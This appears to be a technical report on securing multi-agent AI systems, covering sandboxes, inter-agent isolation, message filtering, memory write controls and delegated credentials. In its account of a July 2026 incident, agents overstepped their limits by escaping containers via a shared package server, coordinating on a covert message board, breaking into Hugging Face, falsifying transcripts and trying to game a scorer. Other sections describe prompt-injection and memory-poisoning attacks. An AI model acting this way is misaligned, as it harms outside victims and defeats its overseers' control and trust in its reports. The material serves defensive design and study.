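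A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. To reach the host, an agent has to escape from the software that runs the virtual machine, and that software offers less to attack than a full kernel. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon's cloud and commercial agent sandboxes such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox run untrusted code in microVMs. One drawback is that a graphics processor is awkward to connect to a virtual machine. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a virtual machine for full isolation but falls back on containers when an agent needs the graphics processor.

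All of these designs trust the host machine. In a hardware-protected virtual machine, the processor stops even the host's operating system from reading or altering the virtual machine's memory. This does little against a misbehaving agent if its supervising software runs in the same virtual machine, because an agent that takes over the machine also takes over its supervisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and the supervisor in another. All the agent's file and network traffic passes through the supervisor's machine, which checks it against a policy and logs it. The checks continue even if the agent gains complete control of its own machine. On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, file access speed fell by less than 15% and network throughput by 51–70%. The prototype works only with Arm's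 version of the technology.

A strong design gives little protection if it is configured badly. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) put models in containers with deliberate weaknesses. Large frontier models escaped reliably when the weakness was a common configuration mistake that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. The experiment did not measure how many real deployments contain such mistakes.

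Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped the purchasing fraud, because no agent had to escape its sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues state that Airlock does not establish the intent of actions its policy permits, and they exclude the misuse of authorised services from their guarantees. A sandbox controls which connections exist, so rules on message content must address whether a permitted message is true or contains a disguised instruction.

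A sandbox also doesn't protect the agents inside it from one another. Li, Huang and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems and found that the agents had no counterpart for 65 of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms, most of them protections. In their tests of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. An assessor should therefore treat agents that share a sandbox as a single agent with all their combined powers.

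### How separate sandboxes become connected

Agents in different sandboxes can still influence one another through anything that both can reach. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for evaluating agents and found possible paths between supposedly independent runs. In one, mini-SWE-agent, the containers joined a default network, and the researchers could read three freshly generated markers in one container from another. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer, and the container could still run code locally. In another, Harbor, each project had its own network and a direct read failed. These tests used no language models, so they show that a path existed but not that an agent would have found it.

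Such paths matter because an agent may follow a plan it would not have come up with. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents carried out harmful actions 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, depending on the model. When they had to continue harmful work already in progress, the rate was 40–95%, 5–45 percentage points higher than when simply asked to do the same harm. The researchers used a modified model to write the harmful beginnings and inserted them directly, so messages that agents find themselves may be less persuasive.

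Connections can also span time, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) counts any lasting shared store as a channel between runs. Connections can also link agents that have nothing else in common. Reid and colleagues give the example of a tool server used by the agents of many organisations. If an attacker compromises the server, its answers can carry instructions to all of those agents. The study recommends that publishers sign their tools and that registries vet them and withdraw bad ones quickly. A signature on a tool doesn't cover the data the tool returns, so quick withdrawal is probably the more useful measure in this example.

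### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with one from Redwood Research.

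The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on containers instead. Each run had its own container, which was supposed to keep the agents apart, and no container could connect directly to the internet. Agents got software packages from an internal server called Artifactory.

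Both separations failed at the package server. It did not keep its users' activity apart, so agents noticed traces of other agents and began to leave notes for them. It also had previously undiscovered flaws, which agents used to reach the internet. *Benchmark Contamination* points out that one shared component was therefore both the channel between the sandboxes and the way out of them. After one agent gained control of the virtual machine around its container, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet directly, but it then got out through the package server.

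METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, and over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among those that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The attackers ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI started for the test never used the board.

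Most of the agents that did use the board were stuck. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR thinks they were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. The first message appeared on the package server on 12 May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused the server to break down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it without the credential that the agents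 had shared. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, with agents still sharing a server. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and had a new message board, which, according to METR, required only the permissions to install packages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp its significance.

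OpenAI found the break-in only after the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about something else that agents were doing inside the company's own systems. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when they compared the stolen credentials each had found.

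That day OpenAI stopped the evaluation and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. It required all workloads in that research environment to run in microVMs, at first with no outbound access, and later removed the package server. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the research model that had driven most of the attack.

OpenAI's lasting changes extend beyond the sandboxes, with high-risk workloads getting two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another around the cluster of machines. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services these workloads can still reach, and preventing workloads from changing their own network limits. It is also adding tripwires, automated attacks on its own defences, a tool that halts evaluations by type, and wider monitoring of the models' reasoning. The company says the wider monitoring would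 have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

METR had the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts, so the scale of what happened is well supported, although the investigators had only six days on site and used AI agents for much of the reading. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded evaluating the effectiveness of the safeguards and planned fixes, so the evidence on that is mainly OpenAI's own statements.

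### Building the system boundary

Stronger containers alone would not have separated these agents, because the package server was open to all of them by design. A system boundary has to include the services that agents share, so the inventory of shared state should cover even services not usually thought of as memory. For each service, the designer asks whether one agent can leave anything there that another can detect. Read access may be enough to leave a trace, since a cache can record what agents have requested.

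| Shared resource | How it can connect agents | How to separate it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server or cache | Requests and uploads leave traces | A fixed set of approved packages, or a cache for each task | Missing packages and repeated downloads |
| Storage | Files outlast the task that wrote them | A new workspace for each task, deleted afterwards | Agents can't build on earlier work |
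| Internal network | Agents contact one another directly | A network for each task, or none | Every useful connection needs setting up |
| Evaluation service | Stored results and error messages pass between runs | A fresh copy for each run | More machines |
| Accounts and credentials | Agents can see or change one another's work | A short-lived credential for each task | More credentials to issue and revoke |

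With the inventory complete, the designer blocks all outside connections and restores only those the work requires. The block has to cover indirect access too, because a workload with no internet connection can still use a service that has one. Blocking stops agents from looking things up and can make a task impossible. The messages in May began when agents could not get files their tasks depended on, and a persistent agent in that position may look for a way around the restrictions. Before tightening the rules, it is worth checking that the task is still possible and giving the agent an acceptable way to report when it can't be done.

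Each task should have its own memory and credentials, and a sandbox that disappears when the task ends. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used it to regain control of the server. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, suggest that dividing memory and privileges may be more robust than filtering prompts alone. Credentials are safest when the agent never holds the real ones. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), each job runs in its own microVM with a placeholder, and software outside the microVM substitutes the real credential only for approved destinations. An agent can still misuse a service it has permission to use, but it can't pass a real credential to other agents. The drawback of this separation is that agents start each task without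 what they learned in the last one.

Few systems can isolate every agent completely, so the designer groups agents into zones. Agents in the same zone can communicate freely, while anything that passes between zones needs permission. At the purchasing firm, the reader would have its own zone because it handles strangers' emails, and the planner and the buyer could share another. Small zones greatly limit how far a message can travel. If 1,200 agents can all use one message board, 719,400 pairs can communicate. If they work in 120 zones of ten, only 5,400 pairs can communicate freely, less than 1% as many. But a single writable server shared by every zone lets all 719,400 pairs communicate again.

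Traffic between zones goes through a gateway. The gateway is a reference monitor, a component outside the agents that enforces fixed rules on every covered message or action. It can check the sender, destination, size and format, and keep a log, though like other such checks it delays some work and blocks some. The gateway should run outside the agents' sandboxes, as the supervisor does in Airlock, so that an agent that takes over its sandbox doesn't also control the check and the log. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the cases it saw were small-scale. In Airlock, the agent cannot alter the log, and earlier entries survive even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor.

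However, the gateway is itself a shared resource. OpenAI's package server, meant to give agents controlled access to software, became the main hole in the boundary. Airlock avoids a common gateway by giving each agent its own, but this requires a second virtual machine for each agent and greatly reduces network throughput. One simple gateway per zone, with a separate firewall behind it, uses fewer resources and prevents a flaw in the gateway from exposing the internet to agents. OpenAI's two layers of network control follow the same principle. Such layers help only to the extent that they don't share a flaw or an administrator's credential.

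Finally, the boundary needs several kinds of test. Escape tests measure whether an agent can get out of its sandbox. SandboxEval, one of the tests that *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews, checks the software that runs an evaluation for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. Isolation between agents needs a separate test, and the method of Wu and colleagues is a good start. The tester puts a new random marker in one sandbox and tries to read it from another. The marker should also be readable from the first sandbox, because otherwise a failed read from the second isn't evidence of isolation.

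The tester should repeat this for every resource in the inventory, and again after deleting the first sandbox, to catch anything that outlasts it. The test takes little computing time, but the tester needs to repeat it whenever the configuration changes. The test can't rule out covert channels, in which agents signal through timing or the load on shared hardware. Airlock reduces these but does not eliminate them.

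### Tight isolation or useful collaboration

The ExploitGym agents had separate tasks and no legitimate reason to talk, so OpenAI could have isolated them completely and lost only some shared infrastructure. Agents working together on the same program do have a reason to communicate. OpenAI calls communication between agents "not inherently problematic" and trains its models to divide work among sub-agents through a collaboration tool. Communication can also make a system safer, as it did in the MESA experiments, so cutting a link between agents may remove a safeguard as well as a route for harm.

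A reasonable compromise is to give the agents in each zone one official, logged channel and treat any other contact between agents as a warning sign. It is unclear whether this would reduce improvised contact, and OpenAI's experience is discouraging. The company believes that training with the collaboration tool taught its models that cooperation is useful, and that they then looked for ways to cooperate when the tool was unavailable. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. An official channel therefore makes collaboration easier to monitor, but the boundary is still needed.

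How tight the zones should be depends on what the agents would lose from being separated. For independent tasks, one agent per zone is best. Agents that need one another can share a zone for the length of a task, with no access to the zones of other tasks. Some researchers propose the same kind of separation on a much larger scale, with sandboxed markets for agents that have different owners. The purchasing firm cannot isolate its reader completely, because the planner needs to know what suppliers are offering. It can limit their contact to a single crossing, but the information the reader sends through it will still come from strangers.

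## Securing the messages and shared memory between agents

The purchasing firm can't keep strangers' text away from its planner, but it can decide what form that text takes and what record of its origin stays with it. Cryptography is the most mature tool for protecting messages, but its benefits for agents are easy to overestimate.

### What encryption and signatures prove

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature is a short code that the sender computes from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the code to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone changes one digit of an account number on the way, the check fails.

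A valid signature doesn't show that a message is new. An intruder who records the planner's signed order for $4,800 can send it to the buyer again a week later. Engineers prevent such replay attacks by including a one-time number or the time in the signed text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agent protocols may be open to both replay and downgrade attacks. In a downgrade attack, an intruder gets both sides to use an older, weaker version of a protocol.

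Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that signatures and tamper-evident logs can establish where data came from, but not whether its source was honest. The firm could encrypt and sign every message on route B and still lose the money, because the reader really did write the note and the planner really did place the order. Signed text can also be harmful. Under A2A, agents find one another through cards and tend to trust them, so a card is a good place to hide an injected instruction, whoever signed it.

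Signatures would help more at the inbox. If the firm verified the senders of its emails, an impostor with a forged address would fail the check, though a dishonest supplier, or a criminal who had taken over a real supplier's mailbox, would pass. (Credentials for delegated tasks use similar mathematics to prove permission.)

Encryption can also interfere with other defences. If two agents encrypt their messages end to end, a gateway between them can see little more than the sender, the destination and the size. The usual solution is to let the gateway decrypt each message, check it and encrypt it again, but then anyone who breaks into the gateway can read the messages passing through it.

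### Filters at each handoff

Filters can check data wherever one agent's output becomes another's input, as well as at the outer edge of the system. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes an open-source set of scanners for jailbreaks, hijacked goals and insecure code. In one example, a travel-planning agent reads websites and can fetch data from booking services. An instruction hidden on a website could make the agent send out private data through the same fetching tool, so the scanners look for signs that the agent's goal has changed.

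Filtering at handoffs gives the defender another chance to catch an instruction that got past the inbox. In the test where three CaMeL agents leaked job applicants' details, the orchestrator's message contained the planted instruction in plain text, and a scanner at that handoff might have caught it. But a filter can only catch what looks wrong in the text it reads. Yang and colleagues cite attacks in which true reports lead a group to a false conclusion, and the email on route B contains no instruction.

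Some agents pass on a model's internal working state instead of text, which can save the recipient from processing the same material again. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that a verifier that inspects only visible messages cannot audit this hidden state. Designers who rely on text filters should therefore be wary of this method, even if it makes the system faster.

### Fixed message formats

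A fixed format limits what one agent can tell another. The sender fills in fields instead of writing a paragraph, and ordinary software rejects any value of the wrong type or outside an allowed list. An injected command can't get through a field that accepts only a date, but a field that accepts any text offers much less protection.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on travel planning. An assistant with access to its user's emails, calendar, medical data and purchases arranged a trip with an outside travel agent, also a language model. In the attacks, the travel agent tried to extract private data or to talk the assistant into acting against the user's wishes. In one attack, the user had asked the assistant to cancel a week's appointments, and the travel agent tried to get it to also delete entries on the day before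 or after that week. A permission list would help little here, because the assistant needs permission to delete entries to do what the user asked.

The design has three firewalls, each a language model. An input firewall turns the travel agent's messages into structured fields and removes persuasive language. A data firewall reduces the user's data to what the task requires. It has no access to the conversation with the travel agent, so the travel agent can't manipulate it. A trajectory firewall compares the assistant's decisions with a set of rules and regenerates any that break them. GPT-4 wrote the rules for the data and trajectory firewalls from logs of simulated conversations.

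The researchers ran each experiment 40 times with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The undefended assistant leaked medical data in 70% of runs. Instructions to reject unnecessary requests cut this to 35%, and the data and trajectory firewalls cut it to zero. Across five kinds of private information, the highest leak rate with these two firewalls was 2%. The firewalls also cut successful calendar deletions from 45% to 0%.

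The paper's best-known results therefore came without the input firewall, which imposes a format. That firewall made a smaller difference against upselling, in which the travel agent pushes extras that still fit the budget. With the other two firewalls and their fullest set of rules, the assistant accepted an average of 0.50 extra packages per trip, and adding the input firewall lowered this to 0.40. With an honest travel agent the figure was 0.10 to 0.18, so some of the manipulation still worked. A language model did the scoring, so small differences are less certain.

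A revised version from 2026 relies more on the structured message format. It drops the trajectory firewall and adds ordinary software that verifies the messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. In travel planning with GPT-5, attempts to extract private data succeeded 88.5% of the time without firewalls. With firewalls, the rate was 6.4% for the user profiles used to derive the rules and 9.1% for new profiles. Across all tests, attempts to make the assistant act against its user succeeded less than 4% of the time.

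Part of the improvement came from releasing information in less detail, such as "London region" in place of an address. On a subset of the travel attacks, 67.3% of the privacy attacks succeeded against an older kind of defence that either passes a piece of data whole or blocks it, compared with 5.5% against the new one. Each firewall adds one model call per turn of the conversation.

These results don't carry over to the purchasing firm's shared memory. Abdelnabi and colleagues assume that the user's stored data is trustworthy, and they don't cover false values in valid fields, such as an invented price. A fixed format may even help a fraudster, because a fake offer without pushy language gives the assistant less reason to be suspicious. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest comparing numbers with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30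 a night.

### Labels that survive summarising

False values are less dangerous when the recipient knows where they came from, but agents constantly rewrite what they pass on. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a memory that a user authorised deleting a database at a certain time. After a handoff, this can become a general statement that the user has the right to delete databases. The one-time permission now looks permanent, although no agent intended to change it.

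Repeated rewriting also loses facts. In an experiment that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues adapt from Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. It could answer about 96% of factual questions from the originals, but under 60% after eight rewrites. Current models would probably lose less, but summaries still tend to leave out words like "unverified" in the middle of a sentence.

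A reliable label must therefore stay outside the text, in a record that ordinary software keeps and agents can't edit. This is the basis of information-flow control, which computer security used long before language models. The software gives each piece of data a trust level. When an agent writes something new, the software assigns it the lowest level of anything the agent had read:

$$t(y) = \min(t(x_1), t(x_2), \ldots, t(x_n))$$

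Here $y$ is the new text, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the items in the model's input when it wrote $y$, and $t$ is the trust level. If the firm gives its own stock figures level 2 and outside emails level 0, an order that the planner writes after reading both gets level 0, however the planner words it. The rule is strict because nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's output.

Applying the rule to whole messages soon labels nearly everything untrusted. Most purchases begin with something a supplier wrote, so a buyer that refused all level 0 orders would buy almost nothing.

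CaMeL reduces this problem by tracking individual values. The interpreter that runs the planning model's program records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. If injected text changes the recipient of an email, the new address is still labelled with the document it came from, so the policy can block anything sent there. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for single agents, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks.

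CaMeL's drawback is that it has to plan before it reads, which doesn't work for tasks where the right next step depends on what the data contains. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks labels for trust and confidentiality as the agent works, without needing a program like CaMeL's. It can also hide untrusted content from the planning model so that the content doesn't lower the trust level of everything that follows. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider fixing the allowed actions in advance inadequate or too limiting for negotiations between agents, because each side has to respond to offers it could not have foreseen.

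With several agents, the labels must also be preserved at each handoff, where the separately protected CaMeL agents were weak. Yang and colleagues describe Maris, which places reference monitors on the declared flows of messages and tool calls between agents and enforces checked policies there. Palumbo and colleagues (2026) take a more general approach with a "policy compiler" for managing security rules across a multi-agent system. Such a compiler could spare the designer from writing every rule into each agent's prompt, where the agent might ignore it.

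Any such monitor protects only the traffic that passes through it. If the reader and the planner also share a spreadsheet that the monitor doesn't cover, an account number can lose its label there. Yang and colleagues find that information is also harder to control when it is paraphrased or sent through covert channels. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that a full history of where everything came from can take up a debilitating amount of storage even for one computer system, and that nobody has yet proposed how to spot malicious events in such a history when the system consists of AI agents.

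### Who may write to shared memory

A false entry in shared memory can reach many agents and appear authoritative to them. Nguyen and colleagues describe this for vector stores, databases that retrieve entries by similarity of meaning, where every agent that searches for the subject receives the false entry as knowledge the system has already accepted. Automatic cleanup can make this worse if an attacker writes an entry that scores as important, and the system keeps it while deleting the low-scoring security rules that should restrain it.

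*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies systems that save a record whenever a team of agents solves a task, then show the three most similar records to all agents before their next debate. A malicious agent can plant a false "correction" in such a record during earlier tasks. The paper warns that honest agents may give the correction extra weight because it seems to come from work that went well. In the basic version of this design, solving a task is enough to save its record, although a correct answer doesn't show that everything in the record is correct.

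The most direct protection is to control what each agent may write. A designer can store claims separately from confirmed facts and let any agent that reads outside text write only to the claims store. A claim counts as confirmed only after it has been checked against a different source. The memory software should record the author, source and date of each entry, because an agent can get these details wrong or be tricked into falsifying them. Claims can also have an expiry date, after which agents no longer see them.

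These controls slow down learning and require someone to confirm entries. They also don't help if someone confirms a false entry by mistake. The system then needs a way to find and repair everything based on that entry.

### Memory vaccines and the security tax

An agent's memory can also be used to defend it. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) gave agents a "vaccine", a false memory of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive version, the agent remembers refusing the request, while in the active version it also remembers warning the other agents.

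The researchers tested the defences in a simulation of seven agents running a chemistry laboratory. After work had begun, they sent one agent a message designed to make the team mix chemicals that would explode. A defence succeeded in a run if there was no explosion. The vaccines described quite different incidents, such as a request to send away the laboratory's microscope. Another group of agents got general safety instructions instead, again in a passive and an active version. Each defence faced 180 attacks, 36 on each of five OpenAI models.

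In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how much the defences reduced helpfulness by giving single agents odd but harmless requests and counting how often the agents complied.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
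| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "security tax" of the title is the cooperation a team loses when its members become more suspicious. Later summaries, including the one by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, attribute this loss to both vaccines and instructions, but the measurements show it only for instructions. For one version of GPT-4o, active instructions and a passive vaccine each prevented every explosion, but the instructions cut acceptance from 91.7% to 16.7%, while the vaccine left it unchanged.

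The advantage in safety is less clear. The active vaccine beat active instructions by only four runs in 180, which could easily be chance. Results also differed greatly between models. GPT-4o mini was no safer with the passive vaccine than with no defence (50% in both cases), but reached 86.1% with the active one. The researchers acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

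Peigné and colleagues published the study in April 2025, but all five models date from 2024 and the attacks were simple, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The method is still useful, because a test that counted only explosions would have made the instructions seem to have almost no downside. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) widens the term "vaccine" to include rules and adjustments to the model itself, and argues that a vaccine against manipulated reasoning won't stop an attack through a tool.

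A vaccine probably wouldn't help on route B either, since it makes agents wary of malicious requests, but the reader's note contains only false facts. The experiment also supports using write controls, because a record of something that never happened changed how agents behaved in unrelated situations, and an attacker who can write to memory could use the same effect.

### Labels and write controls on route B

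Suppose the purchasing firm adopts these measures, and the supplier's email arrives with a new bank account and news of a price rise. The reader can write only to the store of claims, and the memory software labels the entry "outside email" with the sender and date. The firm sets claims to expire after two weeks, so on route B, where the planner searches three weeks later, it would find nothing. If stock runs low within those two weeks, the planner finds the claim with a label that it cannot remove.

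The planner then fills in an order form with fields for the part, the quantity and the supplier's number, but none for a bank account. The buyer looks up the account in a register that only an employee can change, and only after phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had, so the money goes to the real supplier. A sensible firm would keep such a list of approved accounts anyway, but now no message from an agent can override it.

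A registered supplier that falsely reports a price rise is harder to stop. Every field of the order is valid and the account is correct. The false claim has changed the decision to buy rather than any value in the order, so checking each field's label would miss it. The stricter rule, which gives an order the lowest trust level of anything the planner read, would catch this order but also nearly all honest ones.

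| Measure | Fraudulent bank account | Invented price rise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures between agents | No effect | No effect | Issuing and replacing keys |
| Filter for injected instructions | No effect | No effect | Some honest mail blocked |
| Order form without an account field | Stops it | No effect | A separate process for new accounts |
| Labels that the buyer's software checks | Stop it | Flag the order | Review of many honest orders |
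| Reader limited to writing claims | Stops it | Marks it as unconfirmed | Staff time to confirm claims |

A workable compromise is to let outside claims affect when the firm buys, but not how much. A fixed rule sets a maximum quantity from the warehouse system's stock figures, and a person reviews any larger order. The dishonest supplier can then bring forward an order the firm would have placed soon anyway. Abdelnabi and colleagues regard false data in valid fields as an old problem of fraud, which markets handle through verification, reputation and legal liability. A purchasing firm can use all three against a supplier it knows.

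### How much free-form language a system can keep

The order form works because purchasing orders are all alike. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect fixed formats to work best where designers can list most of what agents need to express, as in travel, property and insurance. When agents write code or solve open-ended problems together, more fields have to accept ordinary text, which weakens the protection. They leave open which tasks are too varied for fixed formats.

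Designers who keep free-form language could instead have software paraphrase every message. A paraphrase should keep the meaning but destroy any signal an agent has hidden in its choice of words. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test with ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles develop software by talking to one another. The agents tried to build each of five simple games ten times.

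| Messages between agents | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Rewritten without context | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Rewritten with context | 3 | 14 | 33 |

Rewriting was a poor trade-off because it destroyed most of the successes and some hidden channels survived. The size of the loss is less certain than it looks from the totals, because one game, a painting program, accounted for 7 of the 11 successes lost to rewriting without context, and even unchanged messages produced full success in only 30% of attempts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work from 2024 on the drawbacks of paraphrasing, so newer models might well cope better. But software depends on exact names and details, so a paraphrase that is good enough for conversation can still break a program.

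Leaving agents free to persuade one another is also risky. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that some agents on Moltbook, a platform where AI agents talk to one another, were told to delete their own accounts or reveal secret keys. Attempts to steal data were reportedly hard to tell from normal conversation.

How much natural language to keep in a message probably depends more on what the recipient can do with the message than on the system as a whole. Two agents discussing a draft program inside one zone can write freely, as long as someone tests the program before it runs anywhere important. The purchasing firm's reader can describe a supplier's offer to the planner in full sentences, because some details won't fit any form. The planner's message to the buyer triggers a payment, so it should contain only fields that software can check, and any explanation from the planner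 can go in a log that the buyer never reads.

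## Carrying identity and permission through a chain of agents

Even if every field in an order has been checked, the planner may have had no right to place it. The buyer can verify that the planner sent the order and that the amount is below $5,000, but not that anyone at the firm wanted to spend the money.

Programmers call this the confused deputy problem. In the classic case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file. The request had a valid form, but the compiler mistakenly used its own authority to carry out the user's request.

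When the buyer pays because another agent asked, it is in the same position as the compiler. Yang and colleagues judge a transfer of authority by whether the final action stays within the authority, purpose, resource and scope that somebody originally allowed. To apply that test, the buyer or its payment service has to know the original permission, which the planner's signature doesn't contain.

### Identity, authentication, authorisation and delegation

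Identity specifies which agent is acting, and authentication proves it, for example through the buyer's digital signature. Authorisation specifies what the agent may do. Delegation adds whom it acts for, for what purpose and for how long. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, which means all parties can verify that nobody has altered the claims.

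Most web services handle permissions with OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without knowing their airline password. The user approves a list of permissions, and the app gets a token to attach to its requests. Goswami (2025) points out in *Agentic JWT* that this relies on the app's requests reflecting what the user wants, which is a reasonable assumption when the app runs fixed code. It is less safe for an agent, whose requests depend on how its model interprets the text it has just read. Several agents in one program may also share a token, in which case the service can't tell which of them made a request. The token is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it.

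According to *AI Identity* (2026), when firms use OAuth for agents without modifying it, the agent either replays the user's own token, which makes its actions look like the user's, or gets a broad permanent key. A token that names the user and the agent in separate fields is better than either.

### A credential that narrows at each handoff

Suppose the owner allows the planner to spend up to $5,000 on office chairs from approved suppliers until Friday. The planner finds six suitable chairs and allows the buyer to spend up to $1,200 on that one order. Each permission is a small signed file, and the buyer sends both files to the payment service with its request.

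| | Owner's grant to the planner | Planner's grant to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Office chairs | Order 118, six chairs |
| Limit | $5,000 in total | $1,200 |
| Suppliers | Any on the firm's register | Supplier 27 |
| Expiry | Friday, 5 p.m. | Today, 5 p.m. |
| Further delegation | One step | None |
| Signed by | Owner | Planner |

The payment service starts with the one key it already trusts, the owner's. It uses that key to check the owner's grant, which contains the planner's public key. With the planner's key it checks the planner's grant, which contains the buyer's public key. The buyer has signed the payment request with its own private key, so an intruder who copied the two grants could not use them. The service then confirms that $1,200 is within $5,000, that neither grant has expired and that supplier 27 is on the register. Finally, it compares the payment itself with both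 grants. If $A_k$ is the set of payments that grant $k$ permits, a payment $x$ goes through only if

$$x \in A_0 \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

so an agent gains nothing by writing a more generous grant than the one it received. None of these steps needs a language model. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, lists similar checks. It also requires that the dates run in order, that the recipient of each grant is the one who signs the next, and that the whole chain satisfies the service's policy, such as a maximum length.

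A credential like this would probably have stopped the leak in the test with three CaMeL agents, where the user had asked only for a Slack message to Julie. If the notification agent's grant had permitted only that message, the email service would have refused to send the applicants' details, even though the agent mistook the planted instruction for one from its user.

Designers disagree about how an agent should produce the narrower grant. The standard signed token, called a JWT, can't be changed after signing, so an agent that delegates with one has to pass on all the permissions it carries. An OAuth extension called token exchange lets the agent present its broad token to an identity service and request a narrower one. *CAPMAS* (2026) instead uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting an identity service. In its example, an orchestrator limits the token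 to one area of a company's data, and the next agent limits it to read access before passing it to a database agent.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that a service needs the secret root key to verify a macaroon, so every service that can verify one can also forge one. Prakash's design uses public-key signatures instead and adds a closing record of the result and cost. The agent that did the work writes this record, so it is only a signed claim unless the delegating agent or an outside verifier countersigns it.

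The cryptography takes very little time. In ten runs of a two-agent task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prakash's protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Each handoff made the token about 340–380 bytes longer.

Prakash ran six attacks 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Repeating a fixed software check adds little, so this is closer to six successes than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six attacks but missed an agent that delegated further than permitted and one that left the purpose of a grant blank. Prakash invented the rule against blank purposes, and an agent could satisfy it by entering a misleading purpose.

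### Errors the chain stops and errors it lets through

| What goes wrong | Does checking the chain stop it? |
|---|---|
| The buyer tries to pay $12,000 | Yes |
| The reader sends an order to the payment service | Yes, because no grant names its key |
| The buyer pays a supplier other than number 27 | Yes |
| The buyer submits order 118 twice | Only if the service records which orders it has paid |
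| The planner issues five grants of $1,200 | Only if the service keeps a running total |
| The planner wrongly believes that supplier 27 is approved | Only if the service looks at the register itself |
| Someone has added a fraudster to the register | No |
| The firm doesn't need any chairs | No |

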